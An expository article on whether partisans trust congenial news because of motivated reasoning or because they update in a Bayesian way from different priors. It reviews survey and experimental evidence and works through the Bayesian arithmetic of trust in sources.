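# Do people trust news because it favours their party? Testing motivated reasoning against Bayesian updating

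## What separates motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating?

Motivated reasoning is processing information in a way that shifts one's beliefs towards a conclusion one wants to hold. Psychologists, political scientists and economists study it partly because it might explain why supporters of a party tend to trust news that suits their side and distrust news that does not. The main rival explanation is that people reason honestly but start from different beliefs. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a standard of honest inference, and most use Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new information arrives. In this literature, a "Bayesian" is someone who follows this rule.

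Suppose a newspaper reports that the murder rate in the United States rose under President Obama. A Republican thinks the paper reliable, and a Democrat thinks it unreliable. Their disagreement does not by itself show that party loyalty has distorted anyone's judgement. In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) points out that two people can disagree after reading the news because they held different beliefs beforehand, get their news from different places, or draw distorted inferences. Only distorted inference is a fault in reasoning. If the Republican has heard for years that crime is rising, he would expect a careful newspaper to report it, so the report is evidence that the paper is reliable. The Democrat may have reason to doubt the paper because he has heard different news over the years.

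People can also differ in which sources they trust without engaging in motivated reasoning. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, the political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018) describe a person who wants only the truth about the climate but has little trust in scientists and a lot in a news outlet that calls global warming a hoax. That person ends up exactly as sceptical as someone who wants global warming to be false. They call this problem observational equivalence, meaning that both explanations predict the same data, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. The difference matters in practice because a messenger they trust more might persuade the person who wants the truth but not the one who wants global warming to be false.

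### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior is the probability the person gives a claim before receiving a piece of information, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 67% is odds of about 2 to 1. In this form,

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

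The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the information is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the information is not evidence for or against the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines several readers of a study which finds that humans are the main cause of climate change. He gives the study a likelihood ratio of 3. Donny, a Democrat, starts at 2 to 1 in favour of the claim, multiplies by 3 and arrives at 6 to 1, so his probability rises from 67% to 86%. Daphne, also a Democrat, rises from 33% to 60%. Rita, a Republican, rises from 1% to 3%. Daphne and Rita gave the study identical weight, yet the gap between them has grown from 32 percentage points to 57, and only Daphne now thinks the claim is more likely true than false.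 Rose, another Republican, does not move, because she read the study before the experiment and her prior already includes it. A researcher who saw only the party averages might well report that partisans had polarised over the same evidence, even though none of these readers reasoned badly.

Rita's 1% may be far from the truth, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule, which constrains how beliefs change and leaves the starting point open. Under the rule, the order in which a Bayesian receives two given pieces of information should not alter the final belief, because a product is the same whichever factor comes first. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, build an experiment on that property because rational and motivated learning often look alike.

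The formula does not supply the likelihood ratio either, which is the bigger problem. Kahan imagines a man who is sure that humans are not warming the climate, and who concludes from a contrary report by the National Academy of Sciences that its members lack expertise. The man can multiply his prior odds by a ratio of 1 and still follow the formula. If he always does this, no evidence will ever correct him. Kahan therefore also requires that people weigh evidence by criteria that lead towards the truth and do not depend on what they already believe about the claim.

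In an experiment, Bayes' rule therefore gives a testable number only once the likelihood ratio is fixed. The Bayesian benchmark is the posterior that the rule gives for a person's own prior and a stated account of how the message was produced. Such an account is available for poker chips drawn from an urn but not for newspaper stories.

### Wanting an answer and wanting the right one

The modern psychological account of motives in reasoning goes back to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. It distinguishes an accuracy motive, the wish to reach the correct conclusion whatever it is, from a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that both motives influence which memories and rules of inference a person brings to a problem. Someone with an accuracy motive uses those that seem most appropriate, while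 someone with a directional motive uses those most likely to produce the desired answer.

Experimenters can strengthen the accuracy motive, for instance by warning participants that they will have to justify their judgements to other people. Participants who expect this rely less on first impressions. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the warning worked only when it came before the information, which suggests that it changes how people take information in. More effort does not always improve reasoning, however. In another of the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant details sway their predictions more than other people did.

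Kunda argues that people with directional motives cannot believe whatever they please, because they also try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures and then feel that the record supports the hope. The student does not notice the selection, and so keeps an "illusion of objectivity". A partisan who distrusts an unwelcome report may likewise offer sincere and respectable reasons, so asking people for their reasons does not settle whether a motive influenced their judgement.

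The two motives can also operate at once. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat them as separate in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, so a person may care a great deal about being right and still hope for a particular answer. They note that some writers call all goal-driven reasoning motivated, while most reserve the term for cases where a directional goal dominates.

According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s objected that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Some theorists decided that the dispute could not be resolved. Writing the competing biases into Bayes' rule at least shows what an experiment would have to vary.

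### Where each bias enters the formula

A version of the formula that has room for error looks like this:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{d} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c} \times M$$

The exponents *c* and *d* come from a model that *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) uses to organise decades of experiments. *M* is the motive term that Thaler adds. When *c*, *d* and *M* all equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

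Conservatism means updating too little, which corresponds to a *c* below 1. In the standard illustration, from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, another holds the reverse, and someone draws eight red chips and four blue from an urn picked at random. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people answer 70% or 80%. Across the experiments of this kind that Benjamin pools, the average *c* is 0.20, or 0.38 where participants earned money for accuracy. These experiments mostly used fairly strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) ran a card-deck version with much weaker signals and found the opposite error. People treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and neither this error nor conservatism involves wanting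 a particular answer.

Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence that fits what a person already believes, whether or not the person wants that belief to be true. In the formula, *c* is larger when the evidence agrees with the prior than when it disagrees. (Some authors, including Thaler, instead write a bias towards the prior as a *d* above 1.) The bias appears even in experiments with poker chips, where nobody has a stake in the colour of the urn. In a small 1967 experiment that Benjamin describes, many participants who saw a single chip that contradicted their favoured urn did not change their estimate or became more confident.

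A directional motive raises *M* above 1 for a claim the person wants to be true and lowers it below 1 for an unwelcome one. Thaler describes the person as acting as if they had received an extra signal in favour of the attractive conclusion. Kahan puts the distortion inside the likelihood ratio. In this account, people weigh evidence by how believing it would affect their standing in a group whose values they share. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent because *M* multiplies the likelihood ratio.

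The table shows what different readers believe after reading a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. The conservative reader's exponent of 0.38 comes from Benjamin, but the sizes of the other distortions are made up.

| How the reader weighs the study | Prior of 67% | Prior of 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 86% | 60% |
| Conservatism (*c* = 0.38) | 75% | 43% |
| Confirmation bias (*c* = 1.2 if the study agrees with the prior, 0.8 if not) | 88% | 55% |
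| Motive to believe the claim (*M* = 1.5) | 90% | 69% |

For readers who already believe the claim, confirmation bias and a motive to believe it lead to almost the same posterior. Their effects differ for a reader who wants the claim to be true but currently thinks it false. Confirmation bias leaves that reader's posterior below the Bayesian benchmark, while the motive pushes it above. Such readers are hard to find in politics because people mostly believe what their side would like them to believe. Kahan argues that much apparent confirmation bias is therefore spurious, because political commitment shapes both the prior and the weight given to new evidence.

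Kahan's remedy is to change the political stakes of a piece of evidence and leave the prior alone. In one experiment, he and several co-authors told some participants about geoengineering, a technological response to global warming that would not require restricting commerce. Participants who favoured free markets then rated evidence of global warming as stronger, while those hostile to markets found it less convincing than when they had read about tighter emission limits. Confirmation bias does not predict this shift. Information also divided people along political lines on unfamiliar subjects, such as the risks of nanotechnology, where they had no settled belief to confirm. This is good evidence that confirmation bias is not the full explanation, but weaker evidence against Bayesian updating, because people can honestly draw on general political beliefs when judging a new technology.

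How a motive enters the model affects experimental design. Benjamin represents a preference for one answer as a larger exponent *c* for good news than for bad. If that were all a motive did, it could not change the response to a message with a likelihood ratio of 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. A separate factor *M* would still move beliefs. Thaler's median design depends on this, because its message gives a Bayesian no information about the source. In Rigoli's (2026) *Bayes or Pascal?*, the motive enters later still. A person first computes the correct posterior, then unconsciously adopts whichever belief has the higher expected value. Someone whose posterior for climate change is 20% may still come to believe in it if being right about it would be valuable enough. Confidence in this model is a difference in expected value, so it is unclear what percentage such a person would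 report.

### Asking for probabilities and paying for them

An elicited belief is a probability or estimate that a participant reports, usually with payment for accuracy. The payment follows a scoring rule, a formula meant to make honest reports the most profitable. Thaler asks participants for the probability *a* that a message came from a truthful source. They earn 100(1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if it did and 100(1 − *a*²) if it did not.

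A participant who privately thinks the source is 70% likely to be truthful maximises their expected score by reporting 0.7. That report earns 91 points if the source is truthful and 51 if it is not, which averages 79. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 averages 75, and claiming certainty averages 70. The expected loss is 100 times the squared distance from the honest answer, so it is tiny for small exaggerations but grows quickly for larger ones. Points raise the chance of winning a fixed $10 bonus. If they had been paid as cash, a cautious participant might have moved every report towards 50% to avoid a bad outcome.

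For numerical guesses, Thaler uses a different scoring formula, which elicits the median of a participant's beliefs: the number they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below. The formula deducts one point for each unit of error. Raising a guess by one unit therefore gains a point if the answer is higher and loses a point if it is lower, so participants expect to score best by guessing their median.

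Researchers pay participants for accurate answers because a partisan may call a hostile report false to show support for a party without believing that it is false. This is known as expressive responding, and payment discourages it by reducing what participants can expect to earn from insincere answers. Payment cannot remove a distortion in what a person sincerely believes. If a participant's wishes have already moved a private estimate from 50% to 60%, the participant expects to earn the most by reporting 60%.

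Many surveys instead ask how much people trust a source, on a scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". These answers have no Bayesian benchmark. Two people who both tick "somewhat" may mean different things by it, and no formula specifies which box a person should tick after reading a surprising report. Researchers also cannot pay people for accurate answers, because nothing that happens later can show that a rating was wrong. Ratings can still show what influences people's judgements. In a 2011 study that Kahan describes, he and two colleagues showed people a scientist's credentials and varied, between participants, which side the scientist took on a risk such as global warming or nuclear waste. Participants were much more likely to agree that the scientist was an expert when the scientist took the side favoured by people who shared their cultural outlook. The scientist's position therefore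 affected the ratings. But a Bayesian who already thought the position mistaken would also have rated the scientist lower, and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" gives no way to work out by how much.

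## How large are partisan trust gaps for real news and real outlets?

In surveys of Americans, the gaps are large. *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 9,482 adults about 30 news sources. Among Democrats, 58% said they trust CNN, compared with 21% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 56% said they trust Fox News, while 64% of Democrats actively distrust it.

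The size of the partisan gap depends on how pollsters measure trust. The share of people who trust CNN is 37 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, while 14% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrust it. Net trust, the share who trust an outlet minus the share who distrust it, is therefore +44 for Democrats and −37 for Republicans, a gap of 81 points. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,102 adult citizens in May 2026, found party gaps in net trust of 85 points for both CNN and Fox News and 73 points for the New York Times.

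Gaps are smaller when the question names no outlet. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), a survey of 5,193 adults that September, 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans had at least some trust in national news organisations. For local news, the figures were 81% and 69%. The gap for national news was 13 points in early 2016, 43 in June 2021 and 23 in the 2026 survey, although Pew changed the wording of the question during that period. Trust in a single outlet can change faster. YouGov found that Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points in one year, so party membership alone does not determine how much people trust an outlet.

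All these figures measure trust in an outlet, meaning how reliable a person thinks its reporting is in general. This differs from belief in a particular story, because a Democrat who distrusts Fox News may still believe its report of an election result. Both differ from discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones. Someone can lean towards believing stories that favour their party and still pick the true story over a false one nearly every time.

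Like other unpaid trust ratings, these answers have no Bayesian benchmark, and the pollsters did not ask what respondents had seen of each outlet's record. An 85-point gap could therefore reflect strong partisan motives, very different experience of the news, or a good deal of expressive responding.

### Ratings with the outlet's name shown and hidden

In 2017 the polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, a charity that funds journalism, tested how hiding an outlet's name affects trust in its articles. They built a website that collected recent articles from seven outlets and invited 25,000 members of Gallup's survey panel to use it. The website randomly assigned people to see the outlet's name or not. Over four weeks, 3,432 of them chose which articles to open and rated how trustworthy each one was on a five-point scale.

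The table gives average ratings from Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) for users who saw the articles without pictures.

| Outlet | Democrats: hidden → shown | Republicans: hidden → shown | Party gap: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3.26 → 2.10 | 3.31 → 3.95 | 0.05 → 1.85 |
| Breitbart News | 2.70 → 1.22 | 2.83 → 3.63 | 0.13 → 2.41 |
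| The New York Times | 3.86 → 4.30 | 2.86 → 2.16 | 1.00 → 2.14 |
| Vox | 4.07 → 3.95 | 2.71 → 1.87 | 1.36 → 2.08 |
| The Associated Press | 3.93 → 4.22 | 3.02 → 2.58 | 0.91 → 1.64 |

Democrats and Republicans rated Fox News articles almost the same when the outlet's name was hidden, so nearly the whole party gap for Fox came from its name. But about half of the gap for The New York Times remained without its name, so partisans were also reacting to something in the articles.

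Gallup and Knight ran the website again during the 2020 presidential campaign, with 1,550 users and 11 outlets. *NewsLens 2020* (Gallup/Knight Foundation, 2021) reports that partisans rated articles from friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher than articles from hostile ones when they could see the outlets' names, and 0.51 stars higher when they could not. Almost all of the increase in the gap came from hostile outlets, whose average rating was 3.63 without the name and 2.83 with it. Naming a friendly outlet barely changed its ratings in 2020, although it had raised them in both parties in 2017.

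The Republican gap with names shown was much smaller in 2020 than in 2017 (0.44 stars, down from 1.56). This probably doesn't mean Republicans had become less partisan, because Gallup had also changed the outlets and the rating scale, and it recruited its 2020 users openly online instead of from its panel. In both rounds, people who saw the names could use them to choose articles, so they did not rate quite the same material as people who didn't see them. The effect was probably modest, since in 2020 a typical partisan who could see the names opened 36 friendly articles and 31 hostile ones out of every hundred.

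Jonathan Rothwell, an economist at Gallup, thinks the effect of an outlet's name on ratings is bias. Writing about the 2017 data in The New York Times' *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* (2018), he calls the difference between named and unnamed ratings "brand prejudice" and compares hiding the name to auditioning musicians behind a screen. The comparison works only if an outlet's name is as irrelevant to a story as a musician's sex is to a performance. But if some outlets are more accurate than others, the name is evidence about the story, and readers can rarely check a story from its text alone.

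Rothwell also counts a reader's rating of an article as showing large bias if it is at least 1.5 points from the average rating by people who could not see the outlet's name. By this standard, 35% of readers who saw the names showed large bias. But people who could not see the name also disagreed with one another, so some of this 35% is ordinary difference of opinion.

The star ratings mix trust in the outlet with belief in the story. They do not measure discernment, because Gallup did not sort the articles into true and false. Like the surveys, they lack a Bayesian benchmark, so we cannot tell whether the 1.16 points Democrats took off for the Fox News name was too much.

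### Does a label change belief in a particular claim?

In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) tested whether a news outlet's label changed people's accuracy ratings of a single factual claim, and found almost no effect. They showed 3,932 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, a short article about the bills Congress was debating in July 2017 to replace President Obama's health care law. For some participants, the last sentence correctly stated that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26. For others, it falsely stated that they would lose this cover at 18. The article appeared under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. Participants then rated the accuracy of the false claim from 1 to 4.

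In both parties, people who had read the false version rated the false claim as much more accurate than people who had read the true version did. The headers made little difference. Their only significant effect was among Democrats, whose belief in the false claim was 0.20 points lower under the Fox News header, and Clayton and colleagues could not show that this effect differed between Democrats and Republicans. They conclude that content matters more than source, and that people tend to believe what they read.

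The two experiments asked for different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Gallup's users rated how trustworthy whole articles were, many of them about politics, and could take an article's slant into account. Clayton and her co-authors asked about one checkable fact. They also chose a rule that supporters of both parties liked, so that the claim would not favour either side. This isolates the effect of the label, but it leaves participants with little directional motive except dislike of the network.

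The result is therefore weak evidence against motivated reasoning in general. A Bayesian might not have reacted to the header either, because someone may think that Fox News slants its coverage and still expect it to report a bill's contents correctly.

Clayton and her co-authors acknowledge a further problem with the measure. Participants may have taken the question as a check on whether they had read the article, and answered with what it said instead of what they believed. The researchers point to earlier work in which Mechanical Turk workers and ordinary poll respondents, who have no pay at stake, reacted almost identically to corrections of false claims. That is reassuring, though the earlier work did not test this particular question.

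The experiment measures belief in a story, not trust in CNN or Fox News. It also measures discernment only indirectly, since each participant saw one version and never had to choose between a true sentence and a false one. Clayton and her co-authors did not ask participants for a probability before they read the article, so there is no Bayesian benchmark for how much a CNN or Fox header should have changed anyone's belief.

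### Picking true political stories out of a list

The best evidence on discernment in American political news comes from a paid quiz. For *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) ran 11 surveys of 14,954 people in total between June 2019 and March 2022. Their main results use the nine surveys run by the pollster YouGov, in which 8,437 people took quizzes about the federal government.

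Each quiz listed six short statements, and participants had 60 seconds to choose the three true ones. Anyone who got all three right earned a dollar. The true statements summarised the month's most important political stories, which a panel of journalists had selected from Reuters reports. The same journalists made up some of the false statements, and the rest were rumours that the fact-checking website Snopes had found to be false. After the quiz, participants rated how favourable each statement was to the Republican Party.

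Angelucci and Prat then fitted a model of how people form a belief about each story. If *q* is the probability a person gives to a story being true, the model is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \gamma\,\theta\,\delta^{t} + \alpha\, b\, p + \lambda + \eta$$

Here *γ* is how easy the story is to classify, *θ* is the person's discernment, and *δ* measures how knowledge fades over the *t* months since the story appeared. The story's slant, *b*, is positive if it favours Republicans, and *p* is 1 for a Republican, −1 for a Democrat and 0 for an independent, so *α* is the strength of the party effect. The person's general readiness to believe the news is *λ*, and *η* is random variation. Participants had to choose among the six statements, and *λ* raises or lowers belief in all of them equally, so it doesn't affect the choice and someone who distrusts all news can still score full marks.

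Party has a real but small effect on whether people recognise true news. Given one true story and one false one, people pick the true story 82% of the time on average. Partisans do so 83% of the time when the true story is favourable to their party and 81% when it is unfavourable. Confidence varies slightly more, with 68% thinking the true story at least three times as likely to be true as the false one when it is favourable and 64% when it is unfavourable. Even between very favourable and very unfavourable stories, the rate of picking the true one differs by only 4 percentage points. By comparison, people over 52 pick the true story 6 points more often than younger people, and older, richer, college-educated white men do so 18 points more often than people with none of these characteristics.

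Party matters more for older stories. The difference between very favourable and very unfavourable stories grows from 4 points to 6 when the stories are two to three months old. Angelucci and Prat suggest that people rely more on partisanship as their memory of the facts fades. A Bayesian would do the same, because a prior counts for more when there is less evidence. But people with a directional motive may also find it easier to believe a welcome story when they remember the facts less clearly.

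The estimate of *α* is 0.14, so the odds a partisan gives a story are about 15% higher when the story is one standard deviation more favourable to their side. Either a directional motive or a different prior could produce this increase, since both multiply the odds. If Democrats have honest reasons to find a story that damages a Republican president more plausible, those reasons will also raise *α*. Angelucci and Prat acknowledge that motivated beliefs, one-sided news diets and rational use of partisan priors are all possible causes, and their data do not separate them.

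The quiz measures both belief in stories and discernment, with payment to discourage expressive responding. Participants saw the statements without an outlet's name, so the results do not bear on the large gaps in trust between CNN and Fox News. The model's probabilities are estimated from people's choices rather than elicited directly, and there is no Bayesian benchmark to compare them with.

### Harder questions on contested issues

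A European experiment in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found a gap about nine times as large. The 3,682 participants, from Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, took a paid quiz of 16 questions, each with two possible answers. Most questions were about immigration, climate change, inequality, and disputed matters of science and public health. One question asked British participants whether the census put the Muslim share of the population above 20%. The correct answer is no, which suits supporters of immigration rather than opponents. On each topic, half of the correct answers suited each side.

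The researchers classified people by their views on each issue rather than by party, and measured those views with survey questions at the end. Participants were right 40.5% of the time when the correct answer conflicted with their view, and 18 percentage points more often when it agreed. Random guessing would be right half the time, so lack of information alone can't explain the 40.5%, and something was pulling participants towards the wrong answer.

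That something could be a wish or a prior belief. A person may even oppose immigration partly because they already believed the number of immigrants was very high. Cefala and colleagues call the 18-point difference motivated reasoning, but they say in a footnote that they are agnostic about how much of it comes from preferences and how much from biased priors. Their theory makes the same predictions for both, so the two explanations are again observationally equivalent.

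The second half of the experiment allows a closer comparison with Bayesian updating. Participants took the quiz again, and for each question they saw their first answer and a report that had a 75% chance of being correct. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a Bayesian whose answer conflicts with it should switch only if they were less than 75% sure of that answer. People changed only 31% of the answers that conflicted with a report, although their first answers had been right about half the time. They were also 3.6 percentage points more likely to switch when the report favoured their own view than when it went against it.

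Cefala and colleagues infer from this that one-sided exposure to news cannot be the main explanation for biased opinions, because people also discount unwelcome reports when they see them. This inference is premature, because the researchers kept the survey short by not asking how confident people were in each answer. The experiment supplied the likelihood ratio, but a Bayesian benchmark also requires this prior confidence. If participants felt surer of the answers that suited them, perhaps because of the news they had seen, they would revise those answers less often even if they followed Bayes' rule.

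The gap is 18 points here but only 2 in the American quiz, a difference Cefala and colleagues attribute to difficulty. Their participants averaged 50.5%, and hard questions leave more room for wishes or assumptions to affect the answers. The statistical method doesn't explain the difference, because a model close to Angelucci and Prat's gives a gap of 17 to 21 points on the European data.

Difficulty probably does not explain all of it, however. In a quiz where people were right half the time, an American party effect as strong as Angelucci and Prat estimate would, by a rough calculation, produce a gap of about 5 points, or 10 if the false alternative always favoured the other side. The rest would have to come from other differences between the studies. One plausible source is the classification by issue, since someone's view on immigration probably predicts their beliefs about immigration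 better than their party does.

### Are people lazy rather than biased?

Partisans who believe false stories that suit them might be using their intelligence to defend their side, or they might just not be thinking much. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) tested these two explanations against each other in two studies with a total of 3,446 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants judged the accuracy of true and fake political headlines and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles. The first answer that comes to mind is wrong, so a good score suggests a habit of stopping to think.

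Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test believed fake headlines less and were better at telling them from true ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If people reason to protect their political identity, high scorers should instead be especially good at convincing themselves that fake headlines favouring their side are true. Participants as a whole were also better at telling true headlines from fake ones when the headlines suited their politics than when they didn't. Pennycook and Rand conclude that people fall for fake news more because they don't think enough than because of partisan bias.

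Fake headlines are often absurd, so a moment's thought may be enough to reject them. The same researchers therefore repeated the test with hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events misleadingly. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) found no evidence among 1,973 Americans that more reflective people judged headlines in a more polarised way. More reflective people were again better at telling true headlines from both false and hyperpartisan ones.

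The European quiz supports part of this argument. Cefala and colleagues also gave participants a 12-item test of reasoning with visual patterns. For each extra item participants got right, their accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher on uncongenial questions and 1.2 points higher on congenial ones. Better reasoners knew more of the facts they disliked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use their intelligence mainly to defend their side. But the gap between the two kinds of question did not shrink, because accuracy rose almost equally on both. Ability and education together made as much difference as congeniality only when people at the very bottom of both scales were compared with people at the very top.

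The pattern also varied by topic. On science and public health, the gap widened by about 4 points with each step up a five-step education scale, while on immigration it narrowed by a similar amount. Cefala and colleagues found that better-educated people held stronger views on the science questions, and suggest that these views are more closely tied to those people's identity.

"Lazy, not biased" therefore combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that careful thinking does not usually make partisan bias worse. The evidence for this is fairly good, though science may be an exception. The second is that the bias is small compared with the effect of not thinking. This was not true in the European quiz, where congeniality mattered more than differences in reasoning ability across most of their range.

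None of these studies shows whether the remaining bias is motivated. They measure discernment and belief in headlines or facts, but they have no Bayesian benchmark because the researchers did not ask participants what they believed beforehand. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to be reflective, so people who do well on the puzzles may also know more about politics and may recognise a false headline from that knowledge, without stopping to think.

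## Why might a Bayesian trust congenial news more?

If a thermometer reads 40°C on a snowy day, it is probably broken. People can judge an unfamiliar news source the same way, by comparing its reports with what they already believe. This alone leads partisans to trust congenial news more, even if they have no wish for it to be true.

Suppose an unfamiliar website reports claim A. Before reading the report, Anna thought A was 80% likely to be true, and Ben thought it was 20% likely. Both think the website is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time).

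A reliable website could report A because A is true, or because A is false and the website has made a rare mistake. Given Anna's prior, the probability that a reliable website reports A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A useless website reports A with probability 0.5 whether or not A is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 in favour of a reliable website, and Anna's trust rises from 50% to 60%. For Ben, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so his likelihood ratio is 0.52 and his trust falls to 34%. They read the same report and followed the same rule, which includes no motive, but their trust in the website now differs by about 25 percentage points.

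For a reader who gives A a prior probability *p*, the odds that the website is reliable after it reports A are

$$\frac{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}{0.5} = 0.2 + 1.6p$$

These odds are above 1 whenever *p* is above 50%. The report therefore raises trust among readers who already thought A more likely true than false, and lowers it among those who thought the opposite. A reader at exactly 50% learns nothing about the website from the report.

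Anna would also show a trust gap on her own, because her trust would have fallen to 34% if the website had reported that A is false. The table shows how this gap grows as a reader's prior gets stronger (gaps are calculated from unrounded figures).

| Prior probability of A | Trust if the website reports A | Trust if it reports that A is false | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
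| 60% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 25 points |
| 95% | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

The gap in trust between readers widens as they see more reports. Suppose the website publishes five reports on unrelated claims. Before reading them, Anna thinks each claim is 80% likely to be true and Ben thinks each is 20% likely, and neither ever finds out which were true. Anna's trust in the website rises to 88% and Ben's falls to 4%. In principle, this process could produce party differences as large as those in surveys about CNN or Fox News, though real readers sometimes discover that a report was wrong.

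The exact numbers depend on what readers think a bad source does. If they think an unreliable website is a propaganda site that reports A whatever the truth is, the report lowers both Anna's trust, to 43%, and Ben's, to 21%. The gap between them barely changes.

### The same ambiguity in experiments

Jonathan Koehler described the problem in a 1993 paper on how scientists judge the quality of evidence. The scientists in his study rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their existing beliefs, and Koehler argued that a Bayesian could defend this pattern. Little and Nunnari cite the paper as evidence that researchers have known about the problem for at least three decades.

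Druckman and McGrath apply the argument to research on opinions about climate change. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but knowledgeable Republicans did not change their minds. They may have dismissed the message because it was unwelcome, or because they already had little confidence in climate scientists, in which case a Bayesian would have ignored it too.

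People whose beliefs move away from the evidence may still be Bayesian. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in which a former congressman called for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased their support for action, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that a Bayesian could react this way to a speaker who seems well informed but has opposing interests, because that speaker's advice is a reason to do the opposite.

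They also propose a condition for accuracy-motivated reasoning that the example of Anna and Ben shows to be too strict. Under this condition, someone's prior belief about climate change should not affect whether they rate a report about it as high or low in quality. But Anna and Ben want only the truth, and their ratings of the website still depend on their priors about A. Those priors don't affect the weight they give the report as evidence about A. Both start by expecting the website to be right 70% of the time on average, so both multiply their odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. Anna moves from 80% to 90% and Ben from 20% to 37%.

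The choice of survey question can therefore affect whether a researcher finds bias. A researcher might find no sign of it when asking Anna and Ben how far a report changed their minds about A, but would find a large partisan gap when asking them how good the source was. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) accept that priors can legitimately affect judgements of this kind, writing that it may be perfectly rational to discard information far from one's prior because it may seem more implausible.

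Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) challenge the usual experiments most directly. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, they criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but randomly vary whether its conclusion is congenial. In the other, researchers keep the information the same and vary whether a friendly or a hostile source endorses it. Kahan's experiment, which varied the scientist's position on a risk between participants, is close to the first design.

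Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before they read anything, but afterwards they may differ in more than their motives. A congenial conclusion is more welcome and also fits better with what participants already believe, and a friendly source may seem better informed as well as more likeable. If an experimenter gave a thousand people with Anna's beliefs a report from the website, and randomly varied whether it supported A, average trust would be 60% in one group and 34% in the other. The experiment would show that congeniality causes trust, but none of the effect would come from motivated reasoning.

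Asking participants for their priors is a clear improvement, because a researcher could then calculate that Bayes' rule implies 25 points for Anna. The calculation works only because the example specifies how often each kind of website is right. For real newspapers, a researcher would also have to know what participants think an unreliable newspaper does and how often they think it does it.

### When the motive is already in the prior

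Suppose the evidence Anna has seen supports only a 50% probability that A is true, but she puts it at 80% because she would like A to be true. Her motive term *M* is then 4, which turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1. Chloe also believes A with probability 80%, but she has good evidence for it.

When the website reports A, both women multiply their odds by 2.3 and arrive at 90%. Both also raise their trust in the website to 60%. This follows from the order of the terms:

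$$(\text{prior odds} \times M) \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A Bayesian whose prior odds equalled the whole bracket would give the same answers as Anna at every stage. An experimenter who asks Anna for her belief before the report measures the bracket, not the prior she ought to have had. When he computes a Bayesian benchmark from her answer of 80%, Anna meets it exactly.

Andrew Little formalised the problem in a 2025 article on how to distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. As Little and Nunnari put it, people who think a claim very likely because they want it to be true respond to new information much like people who think it very likely because of real evidence. If motives affect only people's priors, they are therefore almost impossible to detect from how people respond to news, even if researchers pay for accurate answers.

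A test of trust in news can detect a motive only if the motive acts again when the news arrives. Partisans who pass such a test may still hold beliefs that came from wishful thinking years earlier. If they fail, the researcher has found a distortion in how they handle the news itself, which a motivated prior cannot explain.

Weak responses to evidence are no better as a sign of motive. In the model in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), directional motives lead voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and make those beliefs depend less on how well a politician has performed. Chloe shows a similarly weak response without any such motive. The report that moves her by 10 percentage points would move a reader who started at 50% by 20.

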